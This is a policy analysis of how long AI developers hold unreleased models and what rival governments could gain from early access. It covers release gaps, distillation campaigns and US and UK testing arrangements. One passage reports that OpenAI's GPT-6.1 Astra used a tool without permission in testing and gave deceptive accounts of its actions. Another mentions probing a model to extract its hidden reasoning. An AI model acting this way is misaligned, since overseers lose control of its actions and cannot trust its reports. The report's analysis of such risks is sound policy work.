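Two governments could start exchanging hashes of model weights as sealed commitments now, before they have a computer that both trust to open them. To make a commitment, a model's owner needs only an ordinary hash function and somewhere safe to keep the weights. The trusted computer isn't needed until a commitment is opened, so the governments could build it in the meantime.

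## How far unreleased models run ahead of released ones

The case for access before release depends on how long developers hold their best models before releasing them. Developers have published some of the relevant dates, but they don't all measure the delay between the same events.

### The dates on record

The oldest useful case is GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023 after six months of safety research, risk assessment and iteration, according to an OpenAI statement cited by Field and colleagues. This case is more than three years old, so it is weak evidence of current practice.

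Anthropic gave exact dates for employees' first use of Claude Mythos Preview and for its announcement for partners. METR evaluated an early version between those dates, in March 2026.

The starting date for GPT-6 Astra is less certain. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model had reached the company's "Critical" level in cybersecurity, and it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls (Reuters, *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*). OpenAI staff were therefore already working with Astra by then, perhaps for some time. The staged rollout began on 3 September, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* promised wider access within days.

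OpenAI released the successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. Paying customers could use it the same day, according to Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026). thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a newsletter commentary on the model's system card, notes that OpenAI had been using the model internally but does not give a start date. The closest substitute for that date is late September, when OpenAI said it was holding back the intermediate version, GPT-6.1 Astra.

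| Model | First date | Second date | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Start of OpenAI's six months of safety work | Public release, March 2023 | About 6 months |
| Claude Mythos Preview | First use by employees, 24 February 2026 | Announcement of access for partners, 7 April 2026 | 42 days |
| Claude Mythos Preview | METR's evaluation, March 2026 | Announcement of access for partners, 7 April 2026 | 1 to 5 weeks |
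| Claude Mythos Preview, then Fable 5 | First use of Mythos Preview by employees, 24 February 2026 | Public release of Fable 5, 9 June 2026 | 105 days |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's warning about the model, 7 August 2026 | Start of the rollout, 3 September 2026 | 27 days |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, then GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1, late September 2026 | Public release of GPT-6.2, 17 November 2026 | About 7 weeks |

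Negotiators would want to know the release gap, the time from a model's first internal use to its public release, but no row in the table measures it. The 27 days for Astra are a minimum, and the 105 days for Anthropic include the time it took to develop a later model. The difference between GPT-4's six months and Astra's 27 days therefore doesn't show that developers now release their models much faster.

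All of these cases are American. An agreement with China would also depend on how long Chinese developers wait before release, because if the two countries' gaps differ, the distance between their released models won't match the distance between their best ones. A professor from China told Field and colleagues that Chinese AI companies are "very application oriented" and want to make money, which would suggest short gaps. But this is one person's impression, and the professor was explaining why few people in China expect AI to improve itself explosively.

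### Why the record makes the gap look short

Outsiders usually learn about a model some time after its developer has started using it, so gaps measured from the first public mention to release are too short. The sample is also biased towards models that developers released quickly, because a model that is still unreleased has no release date and can't be included in the average.

Suppose a developer has ten large models. It released eight of them 60 days after first using them internally, and it has used the other two internally for 300 days without releasing them. Someone who looked only at the released models would calculate an average gap of 60 days. The average time unreleased across all ten is already 108 days, and it will keep rising until the developer releases the other two or stops using them.

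How much the gap matters also depends on the rate of progress. At the 15 index points a year used earlier to calculate unseen progress, 27 days correspond to about 1.1 points, much less than the uncertainty in a single model's score, which for Kimi K2.6 covered about 11 points. Evaluators could hardly measure the progress they missed by waiting 27 days, but over half a year they would miss nearly seven times as much.

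Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, gave GPT-6.2 Astra 62 points on its Intelligence Index, up from about 57 for the earlier Astra. Anyone who judged OpenAI by its public models on 16 November would have underestimated it by about five points. The same judgment would have been right in mid-September if the new model did not exist yet. Outsiders can't tell how long OpenAI was ahead of its public models without knowing when GPT-6.2 Astra became useful inside the company.

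An unreleased model can also be cheaper to run. According to Mynavi News, the new Astra cost $4.00 per task on the index, compared with $6.24 for the old one. If OpenAI's own costs fell by the same proportion as its customers' costs, it could do about 56% more work on the same budget. A treaty that limited only test scores would not cover that advantage.

### Models that stayed inside

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but held it back. The model was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what work it had done, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). Origo's *Túl veszélyesnek bizonyult az új ChatGPT-modell, az OpenAI inkább nem adja ki* (2026) adds that OpenAI had designed the model to work more independently and to keep going when it met an obstacle. In one test it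 tried to use a tool or service without proper permission. It was also more likely to give a deceptive account of its actions.

A rival government would have had good reason to examine such a model, but a right of access after release would never have applied to it. A right of access thirty days before the planned release might have applied, because the evaluators would probably have started in September, before or around the time that OpenAI changed its mind. An agreement could secure this access by stating that the right to test a model continues even if the developer cancels the release.

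OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 and released GPT-6.2 Astra in November instead. Origo reports that the company may use the base of GPT-6.1 to train later models. If GPT-6.2 is one of these, evaluators who waited for a release would have seen a descendant of GPT-6.1 with its behaviour corrected, but not the version that caused concern. A company that withholds a model from customers can still keep the weights and use them in research.

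On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts produced by a second model, which it had not released, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026). The same model was behind a September claim about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, so OpenAI had been using it for at least some weeks before publishing the manuscripts.

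These manuscripts show that a developer can reveal an important ability without giving anyone access to the model. Mathematicians can check the proofs, but government evaluators can't tell from them whether the model could also attack computer networks. The evaluators also might not recognise the model if OpenAI later sold it under another name. Anthropic offered the same weights as both Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and outsiders know this because the company told them.

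OpenAI had never intended to release the research model that did most of the damage in the Hugging Face attack, so that model had no release gap. It is one of three known OpenAI models in 2026, along with GPT-6.1 and the mathematics model, that mattered before the public could use them, if the public ever could. Outsiders heard of them through a security breach, a cancelled launch and a scientific announcement. A model that caused no accident and whose owner had nothing to announce would probably have remained unknown.

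### What AI researchers expect

Forecasts could help where dates are missing. The interviews by Field and colleagues are useful because many interviewees had worked inside the companies concerned. Half of those who answered clearly expected companies to keep for internal use any models that could substantially speed up AI research, while a fifth expected public release.

Seven of the 25 participants worked at leading AI companies and four had previously. Nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry and two worked at non-profits. Field and colleagues found seven through published papers, eight through conference workshops and ten through personal contacts and recommendations. They wanted a variety of views and deliberately looked for dissenters. Only 14% of those invited took part, and people who already worried about secret AI research may have been more willing to talk about it.

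The 50% figure leaves out five participants whose position was unclear. Depending on what those five thought, between 40% and 60% of all participants expected secrecy. The higher figure in the paper's abstract, 17 out of 25, covers a broader group: everyone who expected companies or governments to *increasingly* reserve advanced coding or research systems for themselves. Someone could expect that trend and still think that companies would release most such models.

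Field and colleagues also had an AI system, Claude, sort the transcripts into these categories. The lead author alone developed the codes for the arguments, so there is no measure of whether a second person would have read the interviews the same way. Participants generally used "internal" to mean that the public would not get the model. Some may have assumed that the developer's own government would get it, which would still leave a rival state uninformed.

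OpenAI has since sold a model that can help with AI research, which counts against the researchers who predicted secrecy. The model, GPT-6.2 Astra, meets OpenAI's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement, according to the system card quoted by thezvi. OpenAI's tests for this included finding out why real research experiments had failed and reducing the time needed to train a small language model. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had not reached the threshold, according to its own system card. OpenAI describes Astra as the first such model it has deployed *externally*, so it may have had a stronger one for its own use.

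### Pressure to release and pressure to wait

The strongest pressure to release a model is the risk of falling behind competitors in public. After OpenAI launched the first Astra, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 beat it on some coding tests, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was cheaper and scored higher on the Artificial Analysis index. If OpenAI had not released GPT-6.2, its best public model would have been about eight points behind Fable 5.2, which scored 65. OpenAI released it 75 days after the first Astra and cut the price of the largest version by 20%, even though it had scrapped one version and paused training of its most capable systems in between.

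Investors add to this pressure. Bloomberg reports that OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, and that the release came days before Anthropic's stock market debut. One interviewee, a start-up founder, thought secrecy was less likely than people assume, because AI companies "need to raise another $20 billion every year" and have to show growing revenue. Four interviewees said AI companies also have a reason to sell because customers know far more about their own fields and may find valuable uses that the developer would miss.

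Competition also gives companies a reason to delay releasing a model, since one that speeds up research is worth more if competitors don't have it. One researcher suggested that $100,000 of computing power might do work that would otherwise cost $1 million in researchers' salaries. Selling that computing power would then make sense only if customers paid more than $1 million for it. The ratio is a guess, and it would probably fall as a company put more of its chips into research and ran out of good experiments. Still, it may help explain why competition could lead a company to release a product early but keep a research model to itself.

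In six interviews, people cited security or the spread of dangerous abilities as a reason for secrecy, including the fear of distillation. A developer can guard against distillation without delaying a release. OpenAI strengthened its protections against unauthorised distillation when it launched GPT-6.2, according to thezvi. If such protections work, fear of copying should lengthen the gap only slightly. If they don't, a company can sell a smaller model and keep the larger one unreleased.

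Testing adds a few weeks to several months to the gap between unreleased and released models. Developers can reduce this delay by testing while selected partners use the model, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6 during a limited preview. If a model fails a test, its developer may never release it, as happened with GPT-6.1. A strict treaty would give developers more reasons to cancel releases, so it could increase the number of models that access after release would never cover.

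Some government requests delay releases. But the possibility also came up in seven interviews that governments would stop companies from keeping powerful research models secret, perhaps by demanding access for their own agencies. A company could then hide less from its own government, though the model would still not be public.

Commercial pressure seems to push developers to release most flagship products within weeks or a few months. It has much less effect on models that a developer built for research or considers too dangerous to sell. A single average would hide this difference. The share of powerful models that are never released probably matters more for an agreement than whether the others take one month or three.

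### Why regulators cannot measure it

Kwon and Casper examined four sets of rules, as they stood in January 2026, and found that none would reliably let governments get the missing dates from their own companies. The rules are the European Union's AI Act with its code of practice, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a proposed US federal law, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act.

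To measure the gap, a regulator would need to know that a model exists, when it became useful and how capable it was at that point. The table shows what each set of rules would provide instead.

| Rules | When they apply to an internal model | What the regulator receives |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Probably when a company puts the model to its own use, though nobody has tested this reading | Mainly the company's general safety framework and reports of serious incidents; a detailed report on the model is due only when the company places it on the market |
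| California's SB 53 | When a large developer uses the model "extensively", which the law does not define | Confidential summaries of risk assessments every quarter; incident reports within 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act | The same undefined condition | The same summaries; incident reports within 72 hours; a register of developers |
| Proposed US federal law | In principle during development, but its ban on unapproved deployment covers only models that leave the company | Code, training data and weights, if officials know what to ask for |

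Kwon and Casper write that officials need information about a model's size, abilities and use to establish that the law covers it, but can demand that information only once they know the law applies. Under the proposed federal law, a company could use a very capable model internally for years without taking part in the required evaluation. This might go unnoticed unless an employee reported it or the company released the model.

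The quarterly summaries required in California and New York come closest to showing how far unreleased models are ahead of released ones, because companies must send them whether or not they release anything. But they summarise risks without including the underlying test results, and neither law gives officials an independent way to check them. Incident reports are even less useful for measuring the gap, since a model could be a year ahead of released models without causing an incident.

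Even a regulator with full access might struggle to say when the gap began, because there may be no single day on which an experiment became a working tool. Public products have numbered versions and launch dates, but inside a company, staff may keep training a model on the company's own code, connect it to new tools and make several variants for different purposes. Kwon and Casper describe a system that its developer assesses in January and then changes every day in February. By March the system may be much more capable, but if the developer considers each change minor, it need not report any of them before the next scheduled summary.

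The same difficulty would affect a treaty that counted time from "first internal use". Negotiators could avoid it by choosing an event with a clear date, such as when a model first gets permission to change the company's code or when more than a hundred employees can use it. The hundred-employee threshold would be arbitrary, but both sides could use access records to check when a model passed it.

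Regulators in some other industries can learn that a product exists before it reaches the market. Kwon and Casper point out that American nuclear plants have government inspectors on site with live monitoring data, and that drug companies must submit their plans before testing a medicine on people.

### Disclosures that would settle the question

Developers could answer most of the open questions without showing anyone a current model. The proposals in this table are a reconstruction, ordered roughly from least to most sensitive.

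| Disclosure | What it would settle | What a rival would learn |
|---|---|---|
| The date of first internal use, published when the model comes out | The release gap of every public model | How long the developer usually waits, and so roughly what it may have now |
| The model's test scores on that date | Whether it was already as capable then, or improved during the wait | How quickly the developer improves a model before launch |
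| A yearly count of large models released, shelved and kept for internal use | How often access after release would miss a model entirely | How many large projects the developer runs |
| The best internal model's score every quarter | How far that model is ahead of the public ones | The developer's current lead |

The first disclosure would take very little effort. Anthropic has already made it for Mythos Preview. OpenAI's system cards have a section on internal deployment, and the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) devotes less than a page to it. Adding the date on which staff first used the model would take one line. If the leading American and Chinese developers all did this for a year, negotiators would have a distribution of gaps instead of a handful of mismatched cases.

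Those dates would not cover models that are never released, so the yearly count is probably more valuable. It should include only models trained with more than an agreed amount of computation, because every developer trains many small ones that do not matter. Alongside the count, each developer should state which shelved models it still keeps. GPT-6.1 would then appear in the figures for 2026 even if OpenAI never mentioned it again.

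The quarterly score is much harder to ask for, since it would give a rival the information that companies keep secret. Companies might first report it to their own governments. Stix and colleagues recommend that developers write a system card before they use a model internally and share it with relevant government agencies and cleared staff. They suggest companies could get help with energy supplies and security in return. Two governments with such reports could then exchange the size of the gap, for example "less than three months" or "more than six", without sharing the scores.

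A rival could check some of these figures later by comparing the declared date with access logs, training records or a sealed commitment the developer made at the time. A false date for one old model would give the rival reason to doubt the other figures. Checking old models would not expose the developer's current work.

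## What a rival could gain from a few weeks of early access

Through early access, an owner loses a share of its lead equal to *c* × *a* / *L*. This share depends above all on *c*, the fraction of the early-access period that the rival can turn into progress. Evaluators might learn an idea, collect a large set of answers to train on, or find a way to attack something, and *c* differs for each.

### Knowing what works

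In 1985, the economist Edwin Mansfield published data from 100 American firms on how quickly information about new technology reached their rivals. On average, rivals knew about a firm's decision to develop a new product or process within 12 to 18 months. They generally knew within about a year how a new product or process worked.

Early access would be very valuable if AI secrets leaked that slowly. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra only 75 days after the first Astra, so a rival would often learn of a development decision after the model was out of date. But AI companies reveal a lot themselves. OpenAI warned publicly about Astra 27 days before its rollout, and Anthropic announced Mythos Preview 63 days before it released Fable 5. A foreign evaluator with thirty days of early access to Astra or Fable 5 would have learned little from the mere existence of such a model.

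The evaluator could still pick up hints about which approaches work. If the rival's developers are spending two months on each of two ways to make a model work for longer without help, a hint might let them drop one. The hint only helps if they would otherwise have made the wrong choice or waited for the release.

We can roughly estimate *c* by multiplying the chance that the rival's evaluators see something that changes its developers' plans by the share of the developers' work that depends on those plans. If the chance is between 10% and 40% and the share is one half, *c* is between 0.05 and 0.2. Both inputs are guesses, and *c* could be higher for a new kind of model or zero for a routine update.

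Limiting the number of questions would hardly reduce this gain, because a good engineer might notice the important thing in an afternoon. Tests that return only a verdict would reduce it much more. Knowing the release date may help a rival commercially, but it does not increase *c*.

### Copying a model through its answers

The most detailed figures on distillation come from Anthropic and are its own claims about competitors. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the developers allegedly used resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. Anthropic says it traced the requests partly through technical data, which in Moonshot's case matched the public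 profiles of senior staff.

Anthropic discovered MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

Anthropic reported much larger numbers in September. Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) reported that the company attributed more than 151 million exchanges to Alibaba and 23 million to Moonshot between May and July, and another 12.1 million to DeepSeek in fourteen days of July. Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) reported that Alibaba's traffic peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day and that Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment.

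Three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, made similar accusations in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They call distillation the core of six Chinese companies' AI development and say it makes development "significantly" faster, but they give no figure in their summary. They also list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek copied to train R1 and V3, although OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after R1 came out. They may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models. China rejected the accusations as "groundless", according to Lim and Kok's *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (2026).

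The agencies also claim that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Fable 5. Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, had already mocked this idea in July. *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports his point that Fable became public on 1 July and K3 launched on 15 July, which would have left 15 days to train a frontier model. Xian left out the three days in June when Fable 5 was first on sale, but they make little difference to his argument. Several AI experts also complained that US officials had offered no evidence.

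K3 still came close to Fable 5 on some tests. Business Standard's *China's Moonshot launches world's largest open AI model, nears US rivals* reported that the testing company Vals AI ranked it second overall, behind Fable 5, even though Fable was off the market for more than half of the five weeks before K3's launch. Distillation may still have mattered, because Moonshot could have copied older Claude models. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* suggests that K3's weaker results in cybersecurity and mathematics could be a sign of distillation. But they could equally mean that Moonshot had concentrated on the skills that popular tests measure.

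### How much the copying helps

Nathan Lambert, who helped train the open model Olmo 3, checked Anthropic's February numbers in *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* on Interconnects. He thinks DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have a negligible effect on a new model. Moonshot and MiniMax may together have collected 150 to 400 billion *tokens*, the words and pieces of words that a language model processes, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. By comparison, Olmo 3's developers used about 20 billion tokens for *supervised fine-tuning*, the stage in which a model learns to imitate example answers.

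Lambert concludes that so much data could meaningfully improve a model, but he does not consider it crucial to the Chinese companies' progress. He also doubts that anyone could easily express the benefit in months gained. His later post, *How distillation is used today*, explains why. Fine-tuning on a stronger model's answers is only the start of a long process, and the strongest model is often not the best source of those answers. The developer must then filter more data and run extensive *reinforcement learning*, in which the model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. The model must generate its own attempts at that stage, so another model's answers cannot replace them.

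Lambert builds open models and is sceptical of restrictions on distillation, so he has a stake in the question. But he describes the steps between copied answers and a finished model, which the agencies' summary does not. His account suggests that a rival could copy a particular skill quickly and still need months to catch up overall.

### How many answers an evaluation needs

The British tests of Chinese models give a rough idea of how much data an evaluator would collect. Five attempts at each of the 70 short cybersecurity tasks make 350 attempts per model. At an assumed average of 100 exchanges per attempt, the evaluation would need 35,000 exchanges, and nine sets of tests of that size would need 315,000. A long attack on a simulated network could require far more than 100 exchanges.

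The table uses Lambert's range of tokens per exchange for all the cases, although the real length must vary.

| Use of the model | Exchanges | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| One set of cyber tests (illustration) | 35,000 | 0.4–0.9 billion |
| DeepSeek, reported in February | 150,000 | 1.5–3.8 billion |
| Nine sets of tests (illustration) | 315,000 | 3.2–7.9 billion |
| Moonshot, reported in February | 3.4 million | 34–85 billion |
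| DeepSeek, fourteen days in July | 12.1 million | 121–303 billion |
| MiniMax, reported in February | 13 million | 130–325 billion |
| Moonshot, May to July | 23 million | 230–575 billion |
| Alibaba, May to July | 151 million | 1.5–3.8 trillion |

At its peak, Alibaba's alleged campaign collected 35,000 exchanges about every 17 minutes. A cap that allowed only one set of cyber tests would stop copying on that scale. Caps work badly against ordinary customers because distillers spread their requests over pools of accounts, as Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) explains. But a treaty evaluator would be a known person with a known account, so the model's owner could enforce the cap.

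A broader evaluation would be harder to make safe with a cap alone. The nine sets of tests would produce 16% to 39% as many tokens as Olmo 3's fine-tuning set contains, and a rival could choose questions whose answers would be useful for training. The owner would then need to stop the evaluators from taking the answers with them.

Supervised premises could limit how much text a rival takes away to train a model. Suppose ten evaluators each read 250 words a minute for eight hours a day on a computer with no outside connection. In thirty days, they could together read about 48 million tokens, or 0.24% of the Olmo 3 set. Even if they remembered every word, they would have little to train a model on. They could still remember ideas, so the premises would do much less to limit the knowledge described earlier.

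The hardest question is whether evaluators should see the reasoning a model writes before its answer. Lambert thinks distillers would find it very hard to train on the answers alone. But evaluators may need the reasoning to discover that a model is planning to deceive them, and METR received it unedited in its pilot with four companies. The owner could let evaluators read the reasoning on the premises without letting them copy it.

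### Copying before and after release

MiniMax's response to the new Claude model suggests that a well-prepared distiller needs about a day to start copying a released model. Thirty days of early access would mainly let a rival start thirty days sooner, and it might lose some of that time waiting for its next training run before it could use the copied answers.

This could change if companies get better at protecting their public products. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) says early evidence suggests that the company's new methods have reduced the data distillers collect by around 90% to 99%. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* reports that distillers now extract 10 to 100 times fewer tokens of Claude's reasoning. Both figures are again Anthropic's own measurements. According to CNN Chile's *Anthropic acusa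 a empresas chinas de copiar su inteligencia artificial*, the company expects that it and the distillers will keep adapting to each other indefinitely, and it has not yet seen a very sophisticated, persistent attempt to get around the new defences.

If the defences work that well, early access without them becomes much more valuable. At the same rate of requests, thirty unprotected days would give a distiller as much data as 300 days on a service that blocks 90% of the copying, or 3,000 days on one that blocks 99%, so *c* could be well above 1. An owner who switches off a model's cybersecurity filters for foreign evaluators should therefore leave on its protections against distillation.

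Such defences may already have protected Fable 5. Infobae reports that Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, tried to copy Fable's cyber skills but turned to the older Opus 4.6 after finding Fable harder to exploit. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill*, an investor's analysis, argues that losing distillation altogether would only temporarily set back the Chinese companies that rely on it. If that is right, early access to one model's answers would also give them only a temporary advantage.

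### A head start over defenders

A rival could also use an unreleased model to find flaws in other people's software before the software's owners have the same tool. The Microsoft Active Protections Program, which warns security companies about flaws in Microsoft's products, shows how hard it is to share such information across borders. Members typically receive details two weeks before Microsoft releases fixes, so they can prepare defences for their customers. They sign agreements to keep the details secret, according to Slashdot's *Microsoft Reportedly Cuts China's Early Access to Bug Disclosures, PoC Exploit Code*.

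In July 2025, attackers exploited flaws in Microsoft's SharePoint software to break into the systems of dozens of government agencies and companies, according to FDD's *Microsoft Severs Chinese Access to Cybersecurity Vulnerability Information* (2025). Microsoft investigated whether a leak from its early-warning programme for software flaws had enabled the attacks. That month, it limited early access for members in countries, including China, that require companies to report flaws to their governments, a spokesperson confirmed in Bloomberg Tax's *Microsoft Curbs Early Warnings to China Firms About Flaws* (2025).

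The leak was only suspected when Microsoft changed the rules. *Microsoft tightens security after SharePoint attacks linked to China*, a post by the security vendor TecnetOne, describes two earlier incidents. In 2012, Microsoft blamed a Chinese company for leaking details of a serious Windows flaw, and investigators also suspected a leak before the 2021 attacks on Microsoft's Exchange email software.

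Microsoft still gives the Chinese companies early access. But it now gives them general written descriptions instead of *proof-of-concept code*, a working example of how to exploit a flaw (Paganini, 2025, *After SharePoint attacks, Microsoft stops sharing PoC exploit code with China*). A model's owner could likewise tell a rival early what the model can do without letting the rival use it freely. Secrecy promises would probably protect the owner even less than they protected Microsoft, because evaluators who work for a foreign government are supposed to report to it.

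Early use of a model could be more dangerous than an early warning about software flaws. Microsoft's early warnings cover particular flaws that it is about to repair, while a capable model may find new ones in many companies' products. Suppose a rival needs ten days with the model to find a flaw, and defenders need twenty days with it to find and repair the same one. The rival can exploit the flaw for ten days if both start on release day, and for forty days if the rival starts thirty days earlier.

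The owner could avoid this by giving defenders access first, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. Foreign evaluators who started 30 days before Fable 5's public release would have been 33 days behind Anthropic's partners. The rival's evaluators could also warn their own country's banks and power companies, which would help the rival without harming the model's owner.

A cap on requests would be a poor defence against evaluators looking for weaknesses in the model itself. CNN Chile describes how one laboratory sent 12,000 requests, each with a different trick, to try to extract Claude's reasoning. The cap of 35,000 would allow nearly three such attempts. The owner would have to read the logs and question any request outside an agreed test.

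### An estimate of *c*

The ranges below are judgements, not measurements. They assume thirty days of early access and compare unlimited remote use with supervised use on the owner's premises, where the owner caps and logs requests.

| What the rival gains | *c* with unlimited remote use | *c* with supervised use |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of what works | 0.05–0.2 | 0.05–0.2 |
| Answers to train on | 0.1–0.5 | 0–0.02 |
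| Attack methods and weaknesses | 0–0.05 | 0–0.05 |

For unlimited copying, the low figure is based on Lambert's view that distillation helps but is not crucial, and the high figure takes the agencies' word "core" to mean about half of a rival's progress. Both figures assume that evaluators face the same protections against distillation as customers. The figure for supervised copying is 0.02, which is 4% of the high estimate of 0.5, because one set of cyber tests would produce at most about 4% of a fine-tuning set the size of Olmo 3's.

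Attack methods have a low *c* because *c* measures only progress in AI, not the damage from attacks, which could be much larger. A method for defeating the owner's protections against distillation might still help the rival's AI progress a little.

If the gains simply add up, unlimited remote use would save the rival between 4.5 and 22.5 days, or 4% to 19% of a 120-day lead. Supervised use would save it between 1.5 and 8 days, or 1% to 7%. The conditions of access could therefore matter more than whether it starts a week or two earlier.

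### Experiments that would narrow it

A developer could test the copying estimate with a model that is already public. It would train copies of a smaller model on 0, 35,000, 315,000 and 3 million exchanges and compare their scores. At 15 index points a year, one point equals about 24 days of progress. If the 35,000 exchanges added 0.1 points, they would save a rival 2.4 days, and *c* for thirty days of access would be 0.08.

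A gain of 0.1 points is far too small to detect on a general index, so the developer would need many repeated tests of the skill it was trying to copy. Even then, the experiment would be better at ruling out a large *c* than at measuring a small one.

An owner could also check afterwards whether a rival had trained on the answers its evaluators received from the model. Lambert notes that some Chinese models call themselves Claude because they have picked up patterns from its answers. The owner could add an unusual but harmless stylistic pattern to all the answers the evaluators received, then look for it in the rival's later models. This would be easiest if the rival published its weights. Even if the pattern did not appear, the rival might have rewritten the answers before training on them.

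A friendly government could estimate the value of knowing what works by asking AI engineers to write down their research plans and predict an unreleased model's test scores. The engineers would then use the model under supervision for a few days and revise their plans. If they barely changed their plans, even the low figure of 0.05 might be too high.

Measuring the head start over defenders requires a different test. Researchers could plant flaws in copies of real software, give attackers a model before defenders get it, and record how long each flaw stays open. They could then repeat the test with defenders going first, to find how many days earlier defenders need the model to eliminate the attackers' advantage.

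## Which governments have been given unreleased models, and which were refused

Governments have already had to decide who may see unreleased models, and their decisions give a rough idea of how much they value being first. The companies that shared or withheld models in these cases are all American, so we can learn much more from them about the United States than about China.

### Agreements with the US government

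In 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give NIST access to their major new models "prior to and following their public release". *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for US lawmakers, quotes this wording and adds that the agreements left out some leading developers and did not provide for informing the public about the tests.

Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed similar agreements in May 2026. According to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, CAISI can evaluate their models before and after public release. The Commerce Department had also renegotiated the two older agreements to fit the Trump administration's AI policy. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reports that Britain's AISI has voluntary agreements with major developers and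 receives models before deployment.

Each of these agreements is between a government and a company. Until September 2026, an American company could apparently let British officials test an unreleased model before the US government had tested it.

Companies have been less willing to open their models to the European Union's AI Office, which has the legal power to evaluate general-purpose models and demand access to them. RUSI attributes their reluctance to the office's role as a regulator. Evaluators under a treaty would probably meet the same resistance, since a bad result could cause legal trouble for the company and diplomatic trouble for its government.

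### The thirty days in Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to design a voluntary framework for "covered frontier models". The NSA's director decides which models are covered, using a classified test of their cyber abilities. A developer may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before its planned release to "other trusted partners". The government helps choose those partners.

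The 30 days count back from the release to partners, which can come long before the public release. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview for partners on 7 April. If the order had already applied, the government could have had access from 8 March, 12 days after Anthropic's employees first used the model and 93 days before the public got Fable 5.

A treaty that borrowed the phrase "30 days before release" without specifying which release could therefore give a rival either 30 or 93 days of early access. If the rival learned at full speed, a state with a 120-day lead would lose a quarter of it in the first case and more than three quarters in the second.

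The order also makes access subject to requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure, which protect a developer from its own government. The Congressional Research Service still sees risks for companies that take part. Officials may ask probing questions about a model's design and training data, and federal systems that hold this information could attract hostile actors. A company would have much more reason to worry about a rival state's officials, because US law could hardly punish them once they were back home.

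The order expressly does not authorise requiring companies to get a licence or clearance before releasing a model. But later that month, the administration asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 at first to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* called this the US government's first such request before a launch. A source told Axios that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wanted to be sure all relevant parts of the government had tested and approved the model. OpenAI complied, though its chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that this arrangement was not the company's "preferred long term model".

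Officials disagreed for weeks about how restrictive and mandatory the programme should be before Trump signed the order. Outsiders cannot easily tell which side won, because the White House does not plan to publish the finished framework. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* reported that it was unclear even who could be a "trusted partner", including whether a foreign government could. In mid-October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed as unresolved whether the framework prevented companies from sharing models with foreign governments. By then, Britain had learned that the US government could at least delay such sharing.

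### How Britain lost and regained access

On 1 September 2026, Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1, a model with relaxed safeguards, for approved partners only. The UK's AISI did not receive it. In *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, Kelly (2026) writes that Anthropic had never before left the institute out of its pre-release evaluations. Citing the Financial Times, Kelly adds that similar US organisations did receive the model, which prompted fears of a "protectionist" trend among American developers.

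Anthropic announced that Mythos 5.1 was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations" and said it was working with the US government to give access to more partners in the US and abroad. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged the refusal in a letter to a parliamentary committee. He also wrote that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*.

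On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the UK's AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). A senior official told Politico that the government wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models. The official also gave the reason "because they're American companies", and said that testing by the US first had been the policy for every new frontier model. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day.

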